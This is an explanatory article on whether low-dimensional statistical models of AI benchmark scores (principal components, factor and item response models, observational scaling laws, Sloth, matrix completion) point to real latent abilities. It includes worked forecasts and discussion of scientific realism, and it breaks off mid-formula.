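# Predictive success of low-dimensional capability models as evidence for latent abilities

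## Capability scores, latent variables and two ways of reading them

A low-dimensional capability model is a statistical model that gives each AI model one or a few numbers based on its test results, then uses those numbers to predict how it will do on tests it has not yet taken. The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred graduate-level science questions or a batch of programming jobs. Researchers have built several such forecasting systems, some of them fairly accurate. The methods come largely from psychology, where they go back to Charles Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence testing. An old dispute in psychology also applies to AI models: whether the numbers stand for abilities that the test-takers have or only condense their scores.

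### The score matrix and its rank

The data form a score matrix, a table with one row per AI model, one column per benchmark (or per question) and scores in the cells. Most cells are usually empty because nobody runs every benchmark on every AI model. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public results for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23.3%. Before they merged duplicates and dropped the rows and columns with the fewest scores, only 7.6% of cells were filled. Forecasting here means predicting the score in an empty cell before anyone runs the test.

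That is possible only if the columns are related. If an AI model's scores on some benchmarks did not help predict its scores on others, the best guess for an empty cell would be the column average. In practice, the columns are closely related. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, on which 96 configurations (each an AI model at a particular reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79.

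The rank of a matrix is the number of independent dimensions needed to reproduce it exactly. For example, if scores on three benchmarks are written as differences from each benchmark's average, AI model A might have +4, +8 and +2, and AI model B −2, −4 and −1. Both rows are multiples of a single pattern, so the table has rank 1, and the pattern plus one number per AI model reproduces every score. If AI model C scores +6 on the first benchmark, the pattern predicts +12 and +3 on the other two. Each row of a rank-2 table combines two patterns, so predicting a new AI model's other scores requires two suitable known scores. Real scores contain noise, so a sizeable table of them almost never has exactly low rank. Researchers therefore use effective rank, the number of dimensions needed to nearly reproduce the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate that their table has an effective rank of 2.

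### Components, factors and item response models

Three families of method turn a score matrix into a few numbers per AI model.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across AI models, with the weights held to a fixed overall size. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. In Zhu's data, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance across the twelve benchmarks, about as much as nine and a half benchmarks would account for if none of them correlated. The procedure only recombines the scores. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, the psychometrician Denny Borsboom (2006) calls a component a "conveniently weighted sumscore" and points out that it cannot cause the scores, just as a total cannot cause the items added up to get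 it.

Factor analysis starts from one or more unobserved variables, called factors, and assumes that they produce the scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) writes the standard version as x = Lf + e, where x is the list of an AI model's scores, f is its position on each factor, L is the table of loadings (how strongly each benchmark responds to each factor), and e is a separate error for each benchmark. A factor on which all or nearly all benchmarks load positively is a general factor. The factors are supposed to account for all the correlation between benchmarks. Among AI models with the same position on every factor, a result on one benchmark should not help predict a result on another, a condition psychometricians call local independence. Kearns shows that principal component analysis has the same algebraic form with the errors set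 to zero. If an odd answer format lowers some AI models' scores on one benchmark, a factor model can assign the drop to that benchmark's error term, while principal component analysis includes it in a component. Zhu prefers factors because components mix what the benchmarks share with what is specific to each.

A factor model is also a testable hypothesis, whereas components can be computed from any data. Borsboom gives the example of the "Big Five" personality traits. Component analyses of personality questionnaires tend to return five components, and some psychologists have described these as biologically based tendencies with causal powers. When researchers fitted a model with five factors behind the scores, it did not match the data, even though the questionnaires had been built around the five components.

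Item response models apply the same idea to single questions. They give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's position on one or more dimensions, the question's difficulty, and its discrimination (how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones). Some versions set a minimum probability to account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, stress that "ability" in such a model is a parameter the model defines and is not the same as accuracy. Two AI models can each answer 70% of the questions correctly and still receive different abilities if their mistakes fall on questions with different discrimination.

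A component score, a factor score and an ability parameter are all coordinates that a statistical model assigns to an AI model from its results. "Capability dimension" is a name for any such coordinate, whether or not it corresponds to anything real.

### A worked example

The simplest item response model has one dimension and treats all questions as equally discriminating. It bears the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

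P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponential is 1 and the chance of a correct answer is one half. As ability rises above difficulty, the chance approaches 1.

Suppose we already know the difficulties of several benchmarks from the results of earlier AI models, and all questions within each benchmark are equally hard, so the expected score is P. A new AI model scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 0. Solving the equation for ability gives the logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is about 1. We can then use this one number to forecast the model's score on every other benchmark on the scale.

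| Benchmark difficulty | Ability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 88% (forecast) |
| 0 | 1 | 73% (observed) |
| 1 | 0 | 50% (forecast) |
| 2 | −1 | 27% (forecast) |

The forecasts can fail. If the new AI model scores 20% on the benchmark of difficulty 1, either the difficulty estimate is wrong or a single dimension is not enough to describe this model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a close relative of this equation to 1,324 real scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Their version multiplies the gap between capability and difficulty by a separate slope for each benchmark. The difficulties aren't known in advance, so they estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that bring the computed scores closest to the real ones. On their scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and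 GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65.

### What the number refers to

The number 1 in the example is a convention. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the forecasts unchanged. In the version of Ho and colleagues, doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves every score unchanged. They therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older commonsense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They say it is not clear what GPT-5's capability of about 2.6 means by itself, and they suggest interpreting it through comparisons, for instance as a fraction or multiple of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

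A scale with a conventional zero and unit can still measure something real, as the Celsius scale does with temperature. The difference of 1 between ability and difficulty stays the same wherever the zero is placed, and the forecasts depend on that difference. It could be a fact about the AI model, or a compact way of recording that the AI model got 73% on one test and will probably get about 50% on another.

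Philosophers of science have asked this question about electrons and genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, realists believe what our best theories say about both observable and unobservable things, while traditional instrumentalists treat descriptions of unobservables as tools for predicting or organizing observations. Applied to AI models, realism is the view that successful capability dimensions correspond, at least roughly, to latent abilities. A latent ability is a property of an AI model that nobody observes directly and that causes the model's results on many tasks. Instrumentalism is the view that capability dimensions are tools for prediction and summary, and that their success gives no reason to believe in latent abilities.

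Psychometricians have argued both sides. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), conclude that it is hard to justify using latent variable models unless latent variables are read as real entities rather than useful fictions. Part of their reasoning is that researchers use the term both for the variable that generates scores in the model's equations and for a number they compute from scores, often a weighted sum, much as a component is. Calling the computed number an estimate presupposes that there is something to estimate. They do not think that a good fit proves the latent variable exists, since many different mechanisms can generate the same data.

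Borsboom's causal account holds that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, resists this realist requirement for language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in the ways people associate with reasoning. He keeps the vocabulary of capabilities because it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what these systems do. But he stops short of pure instrumentalism. He proposes that a term such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other capabilities and to tests, and that the question of whether the capability exists can be left for later.

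In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found no agreed definition of "capability" and set out three candidates. A capability might be reliable performance over a stated range of inputs, a computation that some part of the network carries out, or a factor that explains why results vary across a population of AI models. Realism about capability dimensions starts from the third definition. Anwar and colleagues warn that such factors may have no natural interpretation as capabilities, so naming them could give developers false beliefs.

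### Three claims that often run together

A statement such as "AI capability is low-dimensional" can mean at least three things.

- **Fit:** a few dimensions reproduce the scores already in the matrix.
- **Forecast:** a few dimensions predict scores that were not used to find them.
- **Ability:** AI models have a few underlying abilities, which cause their scores.

Fit is the easiest of these to achieve. Adding a dimension can never make the best possible fit worse, and in a small table a few dimensions will always capture much of the variation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two components account for more than 90% of the variance in each of the complete blocks they could extract from their matrix. One of those blocks has only six AI models, so after each column's average is subtracted, its six rows can span at most five dimensions, whatever the scores are.

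In held-out prediction, the researcher hides some scores, fits the statistical model to the rest and compares its predictions with the hidden scores. Extra dimensions can make the predictions worse, because the statistical model starts to fit noise in the scores it was given. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid scores at random and varied the number of dimensions, the error was lowest at two and rose beyond that. Extrapolation is a harder form of held-out prediction, in which the hidden scores belong to AI models or tasks outside the range of those used for fitting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed a group of newer AI models from the fitting data and predicted each one's missing scores from the scores of older AI models and a few of its own. Two dimensions still did best, at least on a logit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

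The word "predict" can mean either fitting known scores or forecasting new ones. Ho and colleagues compare the scores their framework "predicts" with the actual scores and find an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results (an R² of 1 would be a perfect match). They used those results to estimate the capabilities, so the R² measures fit.

In Zhu's study, the number of abilities inferred from the same data depends on whether one tests structure or prediction. To test structure, Zhu compared the table of scores with random tables of the same shape and kept only factors stronger than chance would produce. Only one factor qualified, and the next strongest was well below the threshold. To test prediction, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time, computed factors from the other eleven, and used them to predict the hidden scores for AI models left out of the fitting. On the four benchmarks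 of main interest, which cover professional and agentic work, a plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance and three factors accounted for 81%, so this test favours more than one dimension. The gain is small, and it reversed when Zhu replaced linear regression with methods based on decision trees, which fitted these benchmarks less well. But it held for every number of factors from two to five and remained after near-duplicate configurations were removed.

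The ability claim is about the AI models, not the table, and either of the other claims could be true without it. The plain average in Zhu's study forecasts well, and using it requires no assumption about latent abilities. Kearns suspects that the dominant factor in several studies is mostly a proxy for the size of the AI models, which is a real property but hardly an ability. Conversely, AI models might have a few abilities even if the benchmarks are too noisy to use for forecasting.

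Successful forecasts of new scores are a better candidate for evidence of latent abilities than a close fit to existing scores. Scientific realists have long given special weight to theories that predict something new, because a theory built to suit known observations will match them whether or not it is true. The dispute is over whether the same reasoning applies to AI models. A few dimensions can forecast their new scores, but does that give any reason to believe that the models have a few underlying abilities, and if so, how strong a reason?

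## Forecasting new tasks with observational scaling laws

Much of the current work on forecasting AI models' scores from a few capability dimensions builds on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Ruan and colleagues reduced scores on eight common benchmarks to three numbers per AI model, then forecast results on other tasks from those numbers instead of from training compute, which earlier forecasts had used. Other researchers had already found that a few factors account for most of the variation among language models. In 2023, David Ilić reported one factor, and Ryan Burnell and colleagues reported three.

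### Scaling laws based on compute

A scaling law is an equation that relates an AI model's error to the resources that went into training it. The usual resource is compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. Researchers approximate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Llama-2 7B, for example, has 7 billion parameters and saw 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Within a family, meaning a set of AI models that a developer builds to much the same recipe at different sizes, the standard law is a straight line in logarithms:

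log(error) ≈ β log(compute) + α

When error plotted against compute on logarithmic axes forms a straight line, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. Benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so researchers usually fit them with a sigmoid instead, the S-shaped curve of the Rasch equation. According to Kearns, a 2024 comparison by David Owen found that sigmoids were the most accurate for individual benchmarks.

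The choice of curve matters most outside the range of the data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves, one that levels off and one that rises without limit, to the same reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. It then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range and diverged only beyond it.

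Ruan and colleagues set out to fix another weakness of compute laws. α and β differ from family to family, and most families have only three to five members, too few for a reliable curve. Their forecasts within the Qwen1.5 family alone were accurate on one task and inaccurate on another, as were those within the OPT family. Pooling the families gives more data, but some families perform much better than others with the same compute.

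### The method in three equations

Ruan and colleagues assume that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few shared capabilities. Lightly simplified, their method has three equations:

S = γB

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β·S + α

In the first, B is the list of an AI model's results on the standard benchmarks, and γ holds the weights that principal component analysis gives to each benchmark. Multiplying them produces S, a list of three numbers. The second equation describes how S grows with training compute C inside a family f. Each family has its own slope θ_f and its own starting level ν_f. In the third, E is the error on the new task, and σ⁻¹ converts it to log-odds, so the error follows a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the three numbers. The weights β and the constant α belong to the task and are the same for every family. (In practice they fit accuracy, which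 is one minus the error.)

A forecast uses only the first and third equations, so the method also works for proprietary AI models such as GPT-4, whose training compute is not public. However, the forecaster needs the AI model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so somebody must already have trained and tested it. Ruan and colleagues stress that S is a function of observed scores rather than a latent variable to be estimated, a choice that matters for the instrumentalist case.

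To check the first equation, they collected results for 77 base models (AI models before any training to follow instructions) from 21 families. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance across the eight benchmarks, and the first three together for about 97%. Every benchmark has a positive weight on the first component, which they call general capability. The weights range from 0.08 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether AI models repeat common misconceptions, to 0.55 for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The second component, which they call reasoning, contrasts maths and coding benchmarks with commonsense benchmarks such as HellaSwag. The third, which they call programming, mostly reflects HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

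The second equation holds well for the first component. In each of the twelve families that Ruan and colleagues plotted, a straight line in log compute accounted for at least 94% of the component's variance, though some of these lines were fitted to only three or four AI models. The slopes differ widely: ten times the compute raises the component by 0.52 among Llama-2 models and by 0.13 among OPT models. This tight link to compute would be expected if the component mostly stands in for scale, as Kearns suspects. The other two components follow compute less regularly. The second falls with compute in Llama-2, rises in Pythia and shows no trend in Falcon.

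### A worked forecast and "equivalent FLOPs"

Ruan and colleagues published the fitted formula for each task. For multiplying two-digit numbers, where they left GSM8K out of the inputs, the log-odds of a correct answer are:

1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 WinoGrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00

Each name stands for the AI model's score on that benchmark, between 0 and 1. The formula gives the following forecasts from the published scores of three AI models that were not used to fit it.

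| AI model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Forecast accuracy | Equivalent Llama-2 compute (10²¹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 840 | 88% | about 820 |
| BLOOM 176B | 387 | 33% | about 49 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 168 | 82% | about 480 |

BLOOM was trained with more than twice the compute of Qwen1.5 7B, so any single curve that rises with compute must rank BLOOM higher. The formula ranks BLOOM far lower because its benchmark scores are worse.

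The last column gives what Ruan and colleagues call equivalent FLOPs (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). They take Llama-2 as a reference family and fit a straight line that predicts its members' weighted sums from their log compute. They then use this line to convert any other AI model's weighted sum into the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it on the task. Qwen1.5 7B's equivalent compute is nearly three times its actual compute, and BLOOM's is about an eighth. The conversion makes the charts easier to read and doesn't change the forecasts. Since the weights differ between tasks, a model's equivalent compute can be different for multiplication than for unscrambling words.

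### Tasks once called emergent

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described some abilities as emergent, meaning that small models performed near chance, larger ones did well, and the improvement could not be predicted from the small models' results. Ruan and colleagues suspected that some of these jumps appeared because there were too few data points. When only five AI models are spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth sigmoid looks like a sudden jump.

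They fitted their curves to the 47 base models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B and forecast the results of the other 30. For two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute because many of the 47 already had near-perfect scores. They also removed GSM8K from the benchmarks for these tasks because it contains arithmetic. Both changes made the forecasts harder. For comparison, they fitted a sigmoid to training compute alone, with one curve for all model families.

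The table shows the typical prediction error in percentage points, which is the square root of the mean squared errors that Ruan and colleagues report. The last two columns include AI models released after the first version of the paper.

| Task | Compute | Three components | Compute, later models included | Three components, later models included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
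| Questions in Persian | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 | 35 | 10 |
| GSM8K, direct answers | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 7 | 21 | 8 |

Forecasts from the three components are more accurate than forecasts from compute in every row, usually with errors smaller by a factor of two or three. An error of 11 to 13 points on arithmetic is still large, although these forecasts extrapolate from AI models that mostly fail at the task to ones that mostly succeed.

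Compute did better in a few of the other tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with the AI models reasoning step by step, forecasts from compute missed by about 6 points and those from the components by 10. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks removes much of the noise that hurts compute elsewhere. Compute also forecast three-digit subtraction better with the original cutoff, but they regard that set-up as trivial because so many AI models in the fitting set already scored near 100%. Both methods failed badly on transliterating words into phonetic symbols, where compute missed by about 65 points and the components by 31. Ruan and colleagues think their eight benchmarks may not cover whatever that task requires.

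### How many components the forecasts need

The first component accounts for most of the variance in the benchmarks, but forecasts from it alone are often poor. Ruan and colleagues repeated every test with one to four components. On three-digit subtraction, the typical error was 60 points with one or two components, 13 with three and 22 with four, so a component that accounts for little of the variance can still matter a lot to a forecast. Forecasts from one component were also worse than forecasts from compute on unscrambling words, though they were better on the Persian questions and on multiplication.

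The comparison also weakens the evidence for three components. Ruan and colleagues say they kept three because these covered 97% of the variance and gave the best results in most of their experiments. They therefore used the held-out scores to help choose the number of components, so the errors in the table's middle columns are probably slightly too low. On one of their two agent benchmarks, two components did better than three.

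The fitted weights are sometimes hard to interpret as abilities. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, by far the largest weight, 34.27, goes to XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what a pronoun refers to. HumanEval comes next with 20.39. Although the forecasts were much better than those from compute, subtraction is unlikely to depend mainly on resolving pronouns. The two benchmarks may just happen to separate the AI models that can subtract from those that can't. Dropping GSM8K also means that the components for the arithmetic tasks are computed from seven benchmarks instead of eight, so the "shared" capability space is not quite the same in all the experiments.

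Results also depend somewhat on the cutoff between weaker and stronger AI models. Ruan and colleagues varied the share of held-out AI models from 60% down to 5%, in two ways for each of the four emergent tasks. Predictions from three components had a lower overall error than predictions from compute in seven of these eight set-ups. In the eighth, on Persian questions, the overall error with three components was about twice that with compute, and a single component predicted best.

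### Chain-of-thought gains

In chain-of-thought prompting, an AI model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Some researchers had argued that this helps only large models, and that the benefit can't be predicted from small ones. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with direct answers and another to scores with chain of thought, again leaving GSM8K out of the inputs. The gap between the curves is the predicted gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

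At the equivalent compute of Llama-2 7B, the published curves give about 6% accuracy for direct answers and 17% with chain of thought. At ten times that compute, the level of Llama-2 70B, they give 17% and 61%. The forecast gain from chain of thought therefore grows from about 10 points to about 44, even though the curves were fitted only to AI models with no more compute than Llama-2 7B. Results were similar for self-consistency, which generates several chains of thought and takes the most common answer.

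This kind of forecast could save developers a lot of work, because they could judge from small AI models whether a new prompting technique is worth pursuing. They may not need all 47 models. Using 12 chosen by a statistical criterion for informative samples, Ruan and colleagues predicted chain-of-thought scores with a typical error of about 11 points, compared with 7 for the full set and about 23 for 12 picked at random.

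### Agents: accurate forecasts on very few AI models

Ruan and colleagues also forecast how well AI models perform as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, such as operating a computer or searching the web. They used overall scores from two collections of such tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top 10% of models on each. Their predictions for the held-out models were typically off by about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had the largest weight in both prediction formulas, which suggested to them that programming ability drives agent performance.

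But the top 10% consisted of only GPT-4 and Claude-2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. One or two accurate forecasts could easily be luck, especially when the number of components was chosen partly by results. When Ruan and colleagues instead held out 20% of the AI models on AgentBench, the typical error rose to about 8 points, and the forecasts tended to be too low. They had no compute baseline for agents because the developers had not published training compute. For the proprietary AI models, they also had to take most benchmark scores from the developers' own reports, which didn't all follow the same testing procedure.

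### The registered forecasts

Hidden scores protect against overfitting only if nobody adjusts the method after seeing them. Ruan and colleagues therefore published all their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them, without refitting, on AI models released later. By September 1 they had collected 20 such models from eight families, including Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B, two of the most capable open models of the time.

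The registered formulas stayed accurate, as the last column of the table shows. On direct answers to GSM8K, the typical error rose from about 3 points to 5, and Ruan and colleagues concede that these predictions were "a bit off". On the two arithmetic tasks the error fell slightly, perhaps partly because the newest AI models could do this arithmetic almost perfectly, and scores are easy to predict once the sigmoid has levelled off near 100%. Compute predicted performance less accurately than the components on every task.

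This is the best evidence in the paper, since neither the weights nor the number of components could have been tuned to AI models that did not yet exist. But it supports a conditional claim, that the formulas can forecast how an AI model with given benchmark scores would do on another task. Ruan and colleagues had to test each new model on the standard benchmarks before applying the formulas, so nobody in May 2024 could have used them to predict how capable Llama-3.1-405B would be.

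Ruan and colleagues also tried three harder benchmarks from a newer leaderboard: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the hardest problems in the MATH collection, and BIG-Bench Hard. Predictions based on the components were off by about 3 to 5 points, and those based on compute were off by 5 to 16. These formulas were not among the registered ones. They also excluded two benchmarks on which open models had barely begun to improve and a third that they thought was too easy to forecast.

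All these comparisons use training compute as the baseline. They show that benchmark scores forecast other scores better than compute does, at least across model families. They don't test whether three components forecast better than some other use of the same scores, such as a plain average or a direct comparison with similar AI models. Ruan and colleagues also say they don't correct for contamination, in which benchmark questions leak into the training data, or for differences in efficiency within a family.

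### Sloth: forecasting AI models before training

Later researchers have extended the approach in several directions, including estimating the missing scores of the newest proprietary models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) counts the papers by Owen and by Ruan and colleagues among its closest predecessors, along with *Sloth* (2024), by Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues. *Sloth* addresses the need to have already trained the AI model by using its planned size and amount of training data to forecast its scores before it is built.

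Sloth (short for "skills scaling laws") has the structure of a factor model. Each benchmark score follows a rising S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of a few latent skills. The level of each skill k in a family f depends on the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t:

θ_fk = α_fk + β_k1 log s + β_k2 log t + β_k3 log s log t

The three slopes are the same for all families. Only the starting level α_fk differs, and it accounts for everything else about a family, such as the quality of its data. One model from a family is enough to estimate α_fk. Sloth also lets size and data have separate effects, whereas a law based on compute treats a small model trained on a lot of data and a large one trained on little data as equal if the product of size and data is the same.

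Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 families. For each test family, they gave it data from only the smallest AI model and used it to forecast the performance of the larger ones. It often beat the alternatives, which included compute curves and a version of the principal-component method that forecasts the components from compute. The most informative comparison is with a version that has no shared skills and fits a separate curve in size and data to each benchmark. Sloth's errors were similar to or lower than this version's. Maia Polo and colleagues see this as a sign that assuming a few skills is a good starting point. The result shows that the assumption reduces accuracy little and sometimes improves it, but a model with fewer parameters to estimate can forecast better on limited data whether or not the skills exist.

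Assuming three skills gave the best forecasts for the model families with results on all 12 benchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues named the skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, based on which benchmarks depend most on each, and they describe the naming as subjective. Reasoning depends mainly on an AI model's size, while knowledge depends on both size and data. Training models to follow instructions raised the instruction-following skill in every family they examined and had mixed effects on the other two. This gives some support for the name, because they did not use the label "instruction-tuned" to define the skill in the fitting.

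They also left Llama 3 70B out of the fitting and forecast its performance on HumanEval, which was not one of the 12 benchmarks. They report decent accuracy, with reasoning by far the most important skill. In Ruan and colleagues' analysis, which included HumanEval as an input, one component mostly represented programming.

The skills are less stable than the forecasts. As in similar factor models, different sets of skills can produce identical predictions, so Maia Polo and colleagues fit Sloth first and then rotate the skills to make them easier to interpret. With two skills instead of three, instruction following merges with the others, and with four, their interpretation of the instruction-following skill no longer holds.

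## Forecasting unseen questions and benchmarks

Each formula that Ruan and colleagues published forecasts a single task, and to fit it they needed results from dozens of AI models on that task and on the same standard benchmarks. Other methods have looser requirements. Item response models can forecast answers to individual questions, even ones that no AI model has answered. Matrix completion can fill any empty cell of a score matrix from whatever scores exist. Researchers have also defined abilities in advance and rated how much of each a question demands.

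### Estimating ability from answered questions

The two-parameter model extends the Rasch equation by giving each question its own discrimination, a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

An AI model's estimated ability is the value that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Suppose two questions both have difficulty 0, but the first has discrimination 1 and the second has discrimination 2. An AI model that gets only the second question right has an estimated ability of about 0.42, while one that gets only the first right has an estimated ability of about −0.42, even though both answered half of the questions correctly. With real data, researchers estimate the difficulties and discriminations from the same answers they use to estimate ability.

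The multidimensional version replaces the single ability with several:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the AI model's positions on the two dimensions, a₁ and a₂ describe how strongly the question depends on each, and d sets the question's overall difficulty. With one dimension, the stronger of two models has the better chance of answering each question correctly, but with several dimensions, one model can be more likely to answer an algebra question correctly and the other a geometry question.

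All these models normally estimate a question's difficulty from earlier test-takers' answers, which a new question doesn't have. The time humans need for a task is one possible substitute. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to results from several benchmarks and found that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of this time. The paper uses this relationship to estimate human completion times from AI models' results. In principle, a forecaster could do the reverse and estimate a new task's difficulty from the time people spend on it.

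### Question parameters from text

Another source of information is the wording of the question. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, first use a language model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A small neural network, φ, then converts the embedding e of question j into a few coordinates. The log-odds that AI model i answers correctly are:

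α_i + u_i · φ(e_j)

The number α_i reflects the AI model's overall success rate, and u_i is its list of capabilities. The dot means multiplying each capability by the matching coordinate of the question and adding up the products. Everything the formula uses about a question comes from its text, so it also applies to questions that nobody has answered.

Shang and colleagues tested this on 11 sets of questions, which they call scenarios, each containing 436 to 29,407 questions. They fitted the formula to 80% of the questions in one scenario, then forecast the answers to the other 20% or to questions from a different scenario. They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

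Within a scenario, the forecasts predicted well which AI models would answer a given question correctly, and which questions a given AI model would answer correctly. Across scenarios, the ranking of AI models often carried over, though how well it did so varied a lot between pairs of scenarios. For the ranking of questions, the AUC fell much closer to 0.5. This is probably because AI models that are strong in one scenario tend to be strong in others, while what makes a question hard is more specific to the scenario.

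Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of the AUC, which makes these results look better than they are. For nine in ten questions, or nine in ten AI models, the forecasts were no better than the reported figure.

Shang and colleagues' comparison with a Rasch-style model, which uses the same kind of text embeddings, is more informative. A Rasch-style model puts the AI models in the same order on every question. The multidimensional model ranked them more accurately in every scenario, so the order must change from question to question in ways that can be partly predicted from the text. Its results against a regression on the embeddings with no shared latent dimensions were mixed. But Shang and colleagues estimate α_i and u_i separately for each scenario, so good forecasts within scenarios don't show that the same few capabilities underlie performance in all of them.

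### Question parameters from a table of required skills

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, get their question parameters from a table of skills instead. For mathematics, they list 35 abilities, some of which are areas of knowledge, such as algebra and geometry, and others cognitive processes, such as multi-step problem solving. A language model proposed abilities for each question and helped sort them into a hierarchy, which experts then reviewed in full. The model also marked which of the 35 abilities each question requires, and experts checked a random 10% of its work.

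For each ability that a question requires, the method subtracts the question's difficulty from the AI model's ability level and multiplies the difference by the question's discrimination. A neural network turns the results into a probability that the model will answer correctly. The network's weights can't be negative, so a higher ability never lowers this probability.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the method to 41 AI models' answers on three maths benchmarks. When they hid 10% of the questions in a benchmark, the average AUC was above 0.81. When they estimated abilities on one benchmark and forecast answers on another, the average AUC was 0.77 to 0.81 according to their results section, but 0.77 to 0.86 according to their abstract. Within physics, chemistry and computer science, each with its own list of abilities, the average AUC was 0.77 to 0.79.

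They compare these figures with an AUC of 0.50 for a one-dimensional item response model, but that baseline could not have done better. In all their forecasts, they give every unseen question the same neutral difficulty and discrimination. A one-dimensional model then gives an AI model the same chance of answering every question correctly, which is no better than guessing.

Under the neutral settings, the forecasts for a given AI model differ between questions only because the questions require different skills. If questions that need multi-step problem solving are harder for every AI model, the method will separate easy questions from hard ones even if all AI models have the same profile of strengths and weaknesses. The good AUC is therefore stronger evidence that the table of skills predicts difficulty than that the individual profiles are accurate.

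Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the profiles are stable. Nineteen of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in each benchmark. For 14 of these, estimates correlated above 0.5 between every pair of the three benchmarks. This is some evidence of stability, although AI models that are good at maths in general would produce such correlations even if the abilities were not distinct.

### Completing the score matrix

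Matrix completion predicts missing benchmark scores from the known ones alone, without individual answers, question texts or skill tables. A streaming service does much the same when it predicts a customer's missing film ratings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built their method, BenchPress, on their score matrix of 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose rank 2 because it gave the lowest error on hidden scores. Each additional dimension adds 217 numbers to estimate, one for every AI model and one for every benchmark, so a rank-5 model would need more than a thousand estimated from 2,604 scores. Those scores are noisy. Repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points, and changing the testing software can shift a score by more than 5. One dimension misses real differences between AI models of similar overall strength, while dimensions beyond the second apparently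 fit more noise than pattern. The best rank for forecasting therefore depends on how many scores are available and how noisy they are, as well as on how AI models differ. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe rank 2 as a property of the current matrix and leave open whether a third dimension will emerge as it grows.

BenchPress starts by converting each percentage score s to the logit scale, log(s/(100 − s)). On this scale the step from 50% to 55% is 0.20 and the step from 90% to 95% is 0.75, which reflects how hard it is to gain the last few points on a benchmark. After standardizing each benchmark's scores to the same average and spread, the method predicts a cell as:

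overall average + AI model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

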